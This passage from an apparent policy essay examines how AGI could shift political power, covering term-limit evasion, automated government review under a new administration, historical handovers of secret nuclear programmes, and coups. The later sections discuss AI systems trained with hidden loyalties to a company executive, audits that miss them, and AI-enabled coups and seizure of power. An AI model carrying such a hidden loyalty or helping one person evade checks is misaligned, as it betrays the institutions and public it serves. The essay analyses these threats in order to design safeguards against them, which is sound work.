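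Courts rarely helped to enforce term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term. Versteeg and colleagues found no other national court that halted an attempt, though Niger's tried. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay in office. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament. A president whose AGI could identify organisers and run the police would have less to fear from such protests.

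The success rates do not show which method works best, because presidents choose the method that suits their circumstances. For example, a president goes to court when the judges are friendly. The rates also exclude presidents deterred by the limit. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted he had wanted to stay on, but he never tried because it would not have worked. Term limits therefore restrain presidents more than a two-thirds success rate for evasion suggests.

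Leaders have continued to evade term limits since the count ended. China removed its presidential term limit in March 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Freedom House listed six more presidents for 2025, but it listed only those who succeeded, and updating the success rate would also require counting those who failed.

The Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Someone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once. Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so he cannot be elected again unless three-quarters of the states agree to change the constitution.

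The Twenty-Second Amendment restricts being elected president rather than serving as president, which has encouraged people to look for loopholes. Versteeg and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar in which a president and vice-president swap jobs between elections and so could hold power for up to sixteen years. The Twelfth Amendment may block this, because it bars anyone ineligible for the presidency from becoming vice-president, but no court has decided whether that covers a person who merely cannot be elected. The question has become more practical. Mulholland (2025) notes in *The Twice and Future President* that the Trump Organization has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and that Trump has suggested he is open to a third term.

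A permanent ban on re-election may not be the best design. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a limit that makes them sit out a term, because they can hope to return. Other parties also have time to grow stronger while the president is out of office. This argument depends on the president believing that a return is possible. If the successor will control AGI and could use it to keep rivals out, the president may see little difference between leaving for one term and leaving permanently.

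### When a successor inherits automated procedures

A new administration inherits software as well as staff. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) argues that systems a democratic government builds in good faith to keep its use of AI lawful can help a later government abuse power.

AI output is uncertain, so an agency cannot defend a decision just by pointing to a language model's answer. It adds thresholds, standard reasons, records and reviews, which together pass some actions and flag others. Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface", a term that does not refer to whether the AI shares human values. A stable boundary helps overseers spot violations, but it also lets insiders learn by trial and error what they can get away with.

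Suppose a new president wants a regulator to harass political opponents. In an ordinary agency, the president's aides would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. In an automated agency, the aides can redraft each case until it passes review. If each draft has a 1 per cent chance of passing review and surviving later challenges, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten independent drafts and 63 per cent with a hundred.

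In Peterson's model, *x* is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, and *s* is how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. If an autocrat takes over, the chance that this quiet kind of abuse succeeds is

1 − e^(−(μ₀ + η*xs*))

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability without standardised AI review, and η measures how much the review adds to it. Better safeguards reduce both. Because *x* and *s* are multiplied, standardising a small pilot project adds little risk, while standardising most of a government adds a lot.

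Standardisation also makes open lawbreaking easier to detect, but with diminishing returns. The total risk can therefore fall at first and then rise. The following numbers are invented, with μ₀ = 0 and η*x* = 1:

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 39% | 51% |
| 1 | 15% | 63% | 69% |

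The first round of reform makes this government safer, but the second leaves it worse off than when it started. Peterson adds that pressure to cut costs can push a government past the safe point, and that the damage may last because later democratic governments may only partly repair the system, which is expensive to rebuild.

Peterson presents a formal model without data and makes three testable predictions. After a change of government, disputed actions that still pass official procedure should be more common where automated review is broader and more standardised. This effect should be strongest where insiders can test drafts quickly. Finally, governments that expand automation in a crisis should later reverse only part of that expansion.

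The result also depends on how much room for interpretation the law leaves. Peterson concedes that the rise in risk may disappear if standardisation removes grey areas quickly enough. The model also treats the AI as an obedient tool. An AGI trained to refuse unlawful orders could resist much as human officials do, at least until the new administration retrained it.

The suggested remedies keep the records that outside overseers need while making it harder for insiders to experiment. An agency could limit how many versions of a decision its political leaders may submit, separate the reviewers from those who carry out decisions, and speed up reversals on appeal.

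### Many short tenures or one long one

Regular elections are very effective at preventing personal entrenchment, since few elected leaders stay in office for ten years. But elections also give the winner full control of AGI, and voters may choose the winner for reasons unrelated to AI. Hashim judges that AI decided few votes in the 2026 midterms, outside some local races and ballot measures, even though the result may transform AI policy. If AI mattered as little to voters in a presidential election, control of AGI could change hands because of an issue such as petrol prices.

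Suppose each new president has a 10 per cent chance of being someone who would misuse AGI. A country that elects a different president every four years has five presidents in twenty years, and a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them is such a person. A country that keeps its first president for all twenty years has only a 10 per cent chance. The expected number of years under a bad president is two in both countries, but in the second, a bad president would hold power for the full twenty years.

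Whether a country is safer with more frequent handovers depends on how quickly misuse of AGI becomes irreversible. If the harm builds up slowly, four years under a bad leader are far better than twenty, and voters who can recognise misuse reduce the risk further. If a president could use AGI to become irremovable within one term, each handover would be another chance for such a president to take office, so more frequent handovers would increase the danger.

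AGI also makes losing an election worse for the loser. A defeated president who thinks the winner will use AGI to prosecute opponents and rig the next election has a strong motive to hold on to power by force. Limits on what any president may do with the system would reduce that motive, and the parties are more likely to agree on them before an election, when neither knows who will win. The limits would have to be in a law to reassure the loser, since the winner could revoke an executive order on the first day in office.

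## Secret weapons programmes across changes of president or prime minister

A new president can restrict an AGI programme only after learning about it, and officials sometimes keep a weapons programme secret even from the people next in line to control it. American and British leaders passed secret nuclear programmes to their successors several times between 1945 and 1961. Historians can now read many of the papers on these handovers, which give a fairly good idea of how much a new leader can decide.

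### What Truman knew in April 1945

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. When he asked the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, about a large unexplained project, Stimson refused to discuss it on grounds of national security. Truman dropped the inquiry and learned no details until he became president, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

Harry Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. According to the book excerpt *American Arsenal* (2015), Secretary of War Henry Stimson waited for the others to leave after Truman's first cabinet meeting that day, then told him about a project to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April, thirteen days into his presidency. Stimson brought General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which was building the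 bomb. Groves came in by a back door to avoid the press, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005).

Stimson's three-page paper, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), dealt with the bomb's long-term consequences. He wrote that the United States would probably have a bomb that could destroy a city within four months. He expected other countries to learn to make one eventually, perhaps in secret, and thought no existing system of international control could cope with that. He therefore called whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, "a primary question of our foreign relations".

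Groves brought a 23-page report, the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), which was mostly about the next few months:

- The first uranium bomb would be ready around 1 August, and Groves saw no need for a full-scale test.
- A second type, made with plutonium, would be ready for testing in early July.
- An air unit had trained for the mission, and its first members were about to leave for their overseas base. The target "is and was always expected to be Japan".
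- The project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March. If the war continued, the total would reach $2,842 million by June 1946.

The Manhattan Project's three main sites employed about 92,000 people, but Roosevelt had allowed officials to tell only seven members of Congress what the project was for.

The meeting lasted 45 minutes. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers, to which Stimson replied that they could not make the report any shorter. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new information in that time.

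### How much choice Truman had

Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". If Truman did nothing, the air force would drop the atomic bomb on Japan in August. To prevent that, he would have had to overrule his main advisers on the bomb in the middle of a war, after the government had spent about $1.5 billion on the project. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, concludes that the project's momentum left Truman far fewer options than Roosevelt had.

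Anders, a historian at the Department of Energy, concluded that both Roosevelt and Truman had approved the first nuclear test, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Roosevelt approved a progress report that mentioned a probable test, during a half-hour meeting that Stimson had requested mainly because of a leak to France. Truman did not object when Groves told him about the plan. Anders had to piece the approvals together from several documents because Groves gave many instructions orally and had no secretariat to record decisions.

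Historians disagree about whether Truman's failure to object amounted to a decision, and largely about whether he seriously considered an alternative. Burr summarises the main positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real decision, because he chose between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris holds that Truman decided only not to override existing plans.

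There is little written record of Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb. Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, explains that his handwritten note "Release when ready" only approved a press statement, though some people treat it as his order to drop the bomb. Prologue cites his diary as evidence that he had decided by 25 July to use the bomb if Japan rejected an ultimatum.

Wellerstein reads the same diary differently. Truman wrote that day that the target would be "a purely military one". Most scholars doubt that he believed this, but Wellerstein thinks he did. Wellerstein argues in an interview (Thomas 2026, *Q&A*) that Truman learned only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city rather than a military base, and that nobody warned him about the second bomb. Stimson and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved the final order for the attacks, and Wellerstein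 has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw it.

One telegram makes this misunderstanding more plausible. On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram saying that the "first one of tested type" would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. It did not cover the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first. An expert would have noticed the words "of tested type", but a newcomer could easily have concluded that there would be only one bomb in early August, when the air force dropped two within three days.

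Truman could change the plan when he knew enough to intervene. He supported Stimson's effort to remove Kyoto from the list of targets, according to the National Security Archive (2017). On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready, and Marshall wrote on the report that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority. Truman had held the same authority a week earlier, but he now knew what the bomb did to a city. That afternoon he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt because he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

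Truman also inherited Roosevelt's promises to Britain. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. Groves's report listed the terms. In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed to continue full atomic collaboration after the war, but someone misfiled the American copy among naval papers, where it stayed for years. The bomb programme survived Roosevelt's death because it had factories, staff and a budget, while the promise of collaboration, which had none of these, soon lapsed.

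### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the army handed the programme to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also banned sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Most members of Congress who voted for it did not know about the wartime agreements with Britain.

The president appointed the five commissioners to fixed terms with the Senate's approval, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 2026. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the Commission. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

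Because the president had to consent each year, bomb production would now stop unless he acted, the reverse of the position Truman had faced in 1945. Truman kept consenting and the arsenal grew quickly, so the rule restrained production only as far as the president wanted it to.

Secrecy continued under civilian control. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* notes that the Commission shaped atomic policy largely in secret, in government-owned laboratories, with staff vetted by the FBI. When the army lost control of the programme, much of the programme's staff and knowledge passed to the Commission. Roy Snapp, Groves's former special adviser, organised the Commission's secretariat, which kept the kind of records that Anders had found lacking in the wartime files. The Commission also outlasted the president who set it up.

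### The hydrogen bomb and the 1952 election

Truman did not run for re-election in 1952, and the Atomic Energy Commission had scheduled the first full test of a thermonuclear device, codenamed Mike, for 1 November, three days before the election. A State Department panel chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wanted to postpone it. Vannevar Bush, a panel member who had helped to start the wartime bomb project, told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that it was wrong to leave the next administration with a more dangerous world without giving it a say in the decision. The panel also argued that a successful test would prove to the Soviet Union that such a bomb was possible.

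Paul Nitze, Acheson's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets would use a delay to catch up and then run their own test. Acheson and the secretary of defence rejected the panel's proposal in October. Truman never saw it, but he let it be known that he would not mind a short delay for technical reasons. A commissioner flew to the Pacific to look for such a reason, but the weather favoured the original date.

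The explosion was equivalent to more than ten million tons of TNT, about five hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes how the president-elect, Dwight Eisenhower, learned of it. On 11 November Snapp, carrying a concealed pistol, brought him a secret letter at a golf club in Georgia. The letter, which Snapp afterwards burned, reported that the test island was "missing". Eisenhower had nowhere to store classified papers, so he turned down a written report on the whole programme and asked the commissioners to brief him in New York, which they did on 19 November.

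Eisenhower had many advantages over Truman: he had been a general, he knew Snapp from earlier work, and he had ten weeks to think before taking office. He told Snapp that the United States did not need enough power "to destroy everything". But he could not undo the test, and the Commission was already carrying out a large expansion. Its budget had risen from $1.6 billion in the 1952 fiscal year to $4.1 billion in 1953. He also did not want more openness. When Snapp mentioned a vague public statement about the tests, Eisenhower objected to telling the Russians anything, and relented only because the Commission had used the same wording before.

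Eisenhower also heard from people outside the Atomic Energy Commission. The day after his inauguration, the acting chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told him that its staff had compiled a long chronology accusing the Commission of delaying work on the hydrogen bomb. The accusation took one side in the scientists' dispute over the weapon and may have been unfair. Even so, it gave Eisenhower a second account of the programme to compare with the Commission's, whereas Truman had depended on Stimson and Groves.

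American voters had no such information. They chose between the candidates on 4 November without knowing that the test had taken place.

### Two plans that Kennedy inherited

John F. Kennedy inherited secret plans from Eisenhower in January 1961 for an invasion of Cuba and for nuclear war. Eisenhower had approved a covert programme against Fidel Castro in March 1960, and the CIA was training Cuban exiles in Guatemala. CIA leaders briefed Kennedy on the programme ten days after his election.

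Cancelling the invasion would have been awkward because the exiles would have gone home and told people that Kennedy had abandoned them. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, called this a "disposal problem". Kennedy also had little time, because Guatemala wanted the exiles to leave and Castro was expecting Soviet aircraft. He let the invasion go ahead but tried to hide America's part in it. He had the CIA move the landing to a quieter place, the Bay of Pigs, and cut back the air strikes. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

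Dulles later wrote in unpublished notes that the planners had expected Kennedy to approve whatever was needed once the fighting began. They had not corrected his belief that the landing could succeed without American forces. Kennedy had more say than Truman, since he altered the plan and could have cancelled it, but he relied on the planners to tell him what his changes would do.

The nuclear war plan was more destructive but easier to change. It called for an all-out attack with more than 3,000 weapons on the Soviet Union, China and their allies, even if China had stayed out of the war. Kennedy received a formal briefing on it in September 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already ordered a revision, and a version with more options took effect in 1962. Kennedy had time to revise the plan because nobody intended to carry it out on a particular date.

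### What Churchill found in 1951

Britain's incoming prime minister, Clement Attlee, knew far more about atomic weapons than Parliament did. In January 1947, he and five other ministers decided to build a British bomb. Attlee left out two senior ministers who had objected to the cost, and did not consult the full cabinet. Parliament first heard about the programme in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned in a short answer that atomic weapons were among those in development.

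When Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he discovered that the Labour government had spent nearly £100 million on the atomic bomb project without Parliament realising it. He was impressed and rather shocked. Britain had not yet tested a bomb, so he could have stopped the project, but he approved a test, which took place off Australia on 3 October 1952.

Unlike Truman, Churchill did not have to rely on the officials in charge, because he had dealt with Roosevelt over the bomb during the war and his friend and scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, knew the subject well enough to challenge them. Cherwell persuaded him to take the programme away from the Ministry of Supply, and a separate atomic authority took over in 1954. Churchill kept the programme's purpose, however, because he wanted a British bomb as much as Attlee did.

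A programme can survive a handover simply because the successor agrees with it. Secrecy still mattered in Britain, mainly because it kept the programme's cost out of public debate. Voters in the 1950 and 1951 elections could not judge the policy, because both parties' leaders agreed on it and neither had told them what it cost.

### How far AGI resembles the bomb

Secrecy helps a programme outlast the leader who sponsored it by removing chances to stop it. Legislators cannot refuse to fund a programme they do not know about, and candidates cannot promise to end it. When a new leader learns of the programme, the people who run it usually explain it, and they decide which risks and alternatives to mention.

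A new president is unlikely to first hear of AGI after taking the oath, as Truman did with the bomb, because companies develop much of today's advanced AI in public view. A presidential candidate can use their products, read Anthropic's share prospectus and ask rival companies or critics what they think. A company also cannot easily hide computing commitments of $800 billion, whereas the army could hide $1.5 billion in its wartime budget.

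The situation in 1952 is a closer match. By then the public knew that the United States had atomic bombs, but very few people knew how many it had or what it had just tested. A new president might likewise know about a company's public model but not about a more capable unreleased one. The public would be even less likely to know that an intelligence agency was using such a model to choose whom to watch.

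An outgoing administration could also copy the timing of Mike. Suppose a defence agency finishes training a much more capable system in the week before an election. The new president could order the agency to delete the weights, but the staff would still know how to train it again, and foreign rivals who heard about it would know that the method worked. Bush's objection and Nitze's reply would both apply here.

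Briefers may have even more influence when the subject is AGI. If the system belongs to a company, the people who understand it best may be executives who want to sell to the government. An agency might also use the AGI itself to write the briefing, and a new president would struggle to spot anything it left out. The 1952 handover suggests that a separate briefing from a second group with its own access to the programme would partly remedy this. A company could refuse to give that access unless a contract or a law required it to.

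The yearly presidential consent that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required for making bombs would be harder to apply to AGI. If Truman had withheld consent, factories would have stopped adding to the arsenal, and the rest of the government would have carried on. An AGI might be processing benefit claims and defending hospital networks as well as planning military operations, so a president who let consent for the whole system lapse would disrupt all of this work. Requiring separate consent for each military or surveillance use would avoid that problem, but only if officials gave the president a complete list of those uses.

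## Coups and how AI could change them

A president controls a government's AGI only as long as soldiers and officials accept that person as president. In a coup, some of them try to put somebody else in charge. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal, open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. The attempt need not be violent. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet attempt, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

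Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, in which a leader breaks the constitution to stay in office or gain power, for example by sending troops to close parliament. A self-coup tends to entrench the person who already controls the AGI, whereas an ordinary coup transfers control overnight, usually for reasons unrelated to how the last government used the system.

### How often coups succeed

According to *coups and regimes*, which used Powell and Thyne's data as of October 2024, plotters had attempted 491 coups since 1950 and succeeded in 245 of them, or 49.9 per cent. That is about four attempts a year for every hundred countries, but eleven countries account for 154 of the 491. Bolivia had 23 attempts. Venezuela had 13, all of which failed.

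Since then, soldiers have taken power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and have tried and failed in Benin and Niger. Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt on the day it happened, 29 August 2026, and announced substantial revisions to their data, so the totals will change. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which counts more kinds of events and starts in 1945, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

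Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that because plotters choose when to act, the success rate of coups measures how much risk they will accept rather than how weak the regime is. A rate near one half therefore doesn't mean that any group of officers has an even chance. In the simplest version of this idea, a plotter who gains G from success and loses L from failure will act once the chance of success exceeds L/(G + L), which is one half if G and L are equal. If AI made coups easier, more plotters would reach this threshold, and attempts would become more common even if the success rate hardly changed.

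### What happens after a coup

Rulers who take power by force risk being removed by force. The LSE student project *can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* found that a coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted risk of another about 10 percentage points higher. The first coup may not be the cause, since the same conditions may have led to both. AllAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts eleven successful military takeovers in Africa between 2020 and December 2025. Two of these, in Burkina Faso and Mali, removed governments installed by an earlier coup in the same period. Powell and Thyne's totals are not enough to calculate a yearly removal rate for coup leaders, because they record coup attempts and not how long each successful leader stayed in power.

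Niger is an example of how the risk can build up. General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew the elected president in 2023, saying the government had failed to defeat jihadist insurgents, but the violence then got worse. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou describes how junior officers and frontline soldiers turned against the junta because they bore the losses but had little say in the war. Some of them joined the coup attempt of August 2026.

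Coups have often led to elections, though less reliably in recent years. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) studied more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Before 1990 most successful coup leaders kept power, but after 1990, 74 per cent of successful coups led to competitive elections within five years. The countries most dependent on Western aid held elections soonest, which suggests that pressure from donors mattered.

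More recent coup leaders have tended to stay in power longer, and some run in the elections that follow. Gabon's Brice Oligui Nguema won 94.85 per cent of the vote in April 2025, according to The Standard's *Africa coups*. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that Guinea's Mamady Doumbouya stood for president after promising to make way for civilians. If a coup gives its leader control of an AGI, a later election may therefore not remove that control.

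Goemans and Marinov also offer a simple model of the plotter's choice, which helps in thinking about AGI. Holding power without elections is worth 1 to the plotter, and losing it is worth 0. Living under an elected government is worth *m*, and leaving the present government alone is worth *q*. The coup succeeds with probability *α*, and a successful plotter who refuses elections keeps power with probability *β*. The plotter refuses elections if *β* exceeds *m*, and attempts the coup in the first place if

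*α* × (the larger of *β* and *m*) > *q*

Suppose, for illustration, that *α* = 0.5, *m* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4. If *β* is 0.5, the plotter's best option after a successful coup is to hold elections. The coup is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is less than 0.4, so the plotter does nothing. Now suppose AGI raises *β* to 0.9 by helping rulers suppress opposition. The coup is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the plotter attempts it and, if it succeeds, keeps power instead of holding elections. In this example, AGI causes a coup by making power easier to keep, even though it doesn't help the plotter seize it.

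### Self-coups

Self-coups, in which sitting leaders illegally seize more power, succeed more often than coups against leaders. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Changing a term limit through the legislature and the courts does not count as a self-coup, because the procedure is legal.

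Over half of these attempts targeted courts or legislatures, around 40 per cent aimed to corrupt an election or keep its winner out of office, and only a quarter involved an emergency declaration. Chin and Wright include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election among the failed attempts.

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. All 190 members present voted to end it, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and martial law lasted only a few hours. Yoon had apparently not secured the support of party leaders beforehand, which Chin and Wright consider very unusual. Most failed self-coups collapse because commanders or party allies defect.

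### Why officers join or refuse

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why defections matter so much by treating a coup as a coordination game. Each officer wants to do whatever the others do, because few want to end up on the losing side or start a civil war. War on the Rocks describes a common alternative view, associated with Edward Luttwak, which treats a coup as a battle that the more competent side wins. Singh studied coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, and interviewed participants in Ghana about seven of them.

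Suppose an army has ten brigade commanders, and each will join a coup only if they expect at least five of the others to join. If they all expect the coup to fail, nobody joins and it fails, but if they all expect it to succeed, all ten join. Only their expectations differ between the two cases; the troops, the weapons and the commanders' opinions of the president are the same.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Historically, they often seized the main radio station, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of Singh's book. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones because others more readily believe that the army is behind them. A government can also defend itself by shaping these expectations. During Spain's 1981 coup attempt, the king telephoned officers and told them to stay away from the plotters.

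The Niger attempt fits this account fairly well. Mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace, and state television went off air for just over an hour. But the presidential guard stayed loyal and recaptured an air base with Russian help, a diplomatic source told AFP (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). The defence minister then announced on state television that the government was back in control.

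A coup therefore needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. The same power to refuse also restrains governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments cannot safely treat security forces or their families too badly.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country without this cooperation. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber security, and robots that can replace soldiers. Their argument has three parts.

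The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A leader must earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but could have developers train an AI to obey. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, because lawmakers and the public will want government AI to follow the law. But heads of state can argue that they are already the lawful commanders of the armed forces, and an army at war might rush to use systems that haven't been properly tested. A developer might train a military system to obey both the law and the president without settling what it should do when the two conflict.

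Second, an AI could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while favouring somebody else's interests. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, few employees may be left to notice a hidden loyalty. One generation of systems could then pass it to the next, long before an army buys any of them. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would still be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without being noticed.

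The third part is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading developers, and security rules could then restrict the best systems to a few executives and officials. These people would have better strategic advice and stronger cyber capabilities than the legislators, judges and auditors who are supposed to restrain them. They could also use that advantage to create hidden loyalties or to win political arguments in favor of an obedient workforce.

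Different groups would benefit from different parts of the argument:

| Who might attempt it | Main advantage | Ordinary check that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal authority over automated armed forces and offices | Soldiers and officials who refuse or alert the press |
| Senior military officers | Command of automated units, access to secret capabilities | Other units' unwillingness to join |
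| Leaders of an AI project | Hidden loyalties, exclusive access | Employees who object, auditors with weaker tools |

An AI company's leaders would not fit Powell and Thyne's definition of coup plotters unless they held a position in the state, so past coups offer little guidance on how likely they are to attempt one. Strikes against a coup by any of the three groups would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. After a successful coup, the new ruler could also use AI to replace the human allies who helped. Those allies are the people most likely to carry out the next coup, so replacing them would remove one of the main reasons rulers who take power by force are insecure.

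*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that AI increases a state's capacity but makes its leader rely on the companies that provide the AI. Even if automation meant a president no longer needed generals, he or she might still depend on a cloud provider.

### Testing the safeguards

Forethought proposes rules on how governments and companies may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to powerful systems, and several suppliers for critical systems. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. The hardest case is a head of state who appoints the auditors, can dismiss them, and decides what they may see.

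Rules help only if the head of state cannot change them alone, so an executive order is not enough. A contract is better because the government needs the supplier's agreement to change it, although it can pressure the supplier. Developers can also train a system to refuse illegal orders, but somebody must decide what is illegal when the law is unclear. If the system defers to the government's own lawyers, the head of state effectively decides. Having it defer completely to a court or committee would instead give that body the power to stage a coup.

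Audits offer almost no protection in this case. An auditor who depends on the president for a job can certify a system that obeys the president above the law. Even honest auditors may miss a hidden loyalty. In tests reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without access to a model's inner workings rarely detected one, although they did better once they knew whom to suspect. Auditors could restrain a president only if they answered to somebody else, such as a legislature where the opposition has real power, and had full access to the model and its training data.

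Shared access is a more reliable safeguard than auditing because it doesn't depend on the auditors' honesty. If opposition legislators, courts and the developer's employees can use systems as capable as the president's, they can check official claims and plan a response. The president might cut off their access by declaring the systems secret, but they would notice and could treat it as a warning. Forethought would still keep military capabilities within government, supervised by several bodies, because wide access would help terrorists and hostile states.

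Buying military AI from several suppliers protects a country against a disloyal company. If one of three suppliers has corrupted its systems, the other two suppliers' systems can still resist. But using several suppliers doesn't stop a president whom all their systems openly obey. To prevent that kind of coup, Forethought suggests dividing command so that no one person can direct enough military AI to carry it out. For example, large operations could need several officials' approval, and courts could have a veto.

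*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that division works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Three suppliers that rent computers from the same company are not fully independent, and neither are three commanders whom the president can dismiss at the same time. Dictators who split up their armed forces to prevent coups also face a significant risk of military retaliation, according to *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025).

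Imperfect safeguards may still prevent many coup attempts. Davidson and colleagues think that some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so safeguards that can't be removed without a visible struggle could deter them. Like legal limits on a president's use of AGI, these safeguards would be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will be in control.

### Objections

Armies may adopt AI too slowly for any of this to matter soon, because they are cautious about weapons that act without human control and their commanders do not want to become unnecessary. Forethought replies that competition between countries will speed up adoption, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Singh's account weakens the second point, because a few battalions succeed when the rest of the army stands aside, and human officers might be much less willing to do that for machines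 controlled by one person. But slow military adoption would do little to prevent a self-coup in which an incumbent used AI in tax offices, courts and police forces to gradually weaken the opposition.

If armies automate, they will have to decide whether their systems may refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI in charge of dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey, as human soldiers can. It suggests that if this is too risky, perhaps nobody should build such systems.

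Rival AI systems could also plausibly keep one another in check while several developers have similar capabilities. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging the developers into a single national project unless other dangers require it. However, competition is a better defence against a company executive than against a president, because rival companies in the same country all answer to the same government.

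Another objection is that rulers need legitimacy as well as force. Coup leaders still hold elections, and foreign governments can refuse to recognise or trade with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment, since one must also explain why attempts to correct it would fail. But public opposition is not guaranteed. In Benin, support for army rule rose from less than 11 per cent in the survey round that ended in 2013 to about one in three by 2025, according to allAfrica. Foreign pressure seems to have worked best on countries that needed Western aid, and a government with AGI would probably not need that aid.

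A leader could use fear of an AI-enabled coup as an excuse to carry one out. Powell and Thyne exclude alleged plots from their data partly because governments invent them to justify emergency rule, and Yoon said he was declaring martial law to stop "anti-state forces". Claims about hidden loyalties are particularly useful for such accusations because they are hard to disprove. If a president claims that a company has built an AI that secretly serves its chief executive, the company cannot easily prove otherwise, since an audit would also find nothing if the loyalty were well hidden. The president could then take over the company's systems as a precaution and gain the control that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. One protection would be to require evidence of an actual attempt, and a decision by a court or legislature, before the government may take control.

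## What happens when a dictator dies in office

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how rulers left power in dictatorships, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31 per cent died in office, while protests removed 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent. Death in office is even more common in personalist regimes, where one person, rather than a party, army or royal house, decides policy and appointments. Half of the long-serving personalist rulers aged 65 or over left power this way. A dictator who personally controlled an AGI would probably run a personalist regime.

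### Why dictators rarely name an heir

A ruler can arrange the succession in advance, but doing so is dangerous. The political scientist John Herz described the danger in 1952 and called it the "crown-prince problem". The economist Gordon Tullock took up the argument in *Autocracy* (1987). Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, set out the ruler's two options:

- If the ruler names nobody, supporters cannot expect anyone to reward their loyalty after the ruler dies. They foresee a struggle, and some may be tempted to seize power before it starts.
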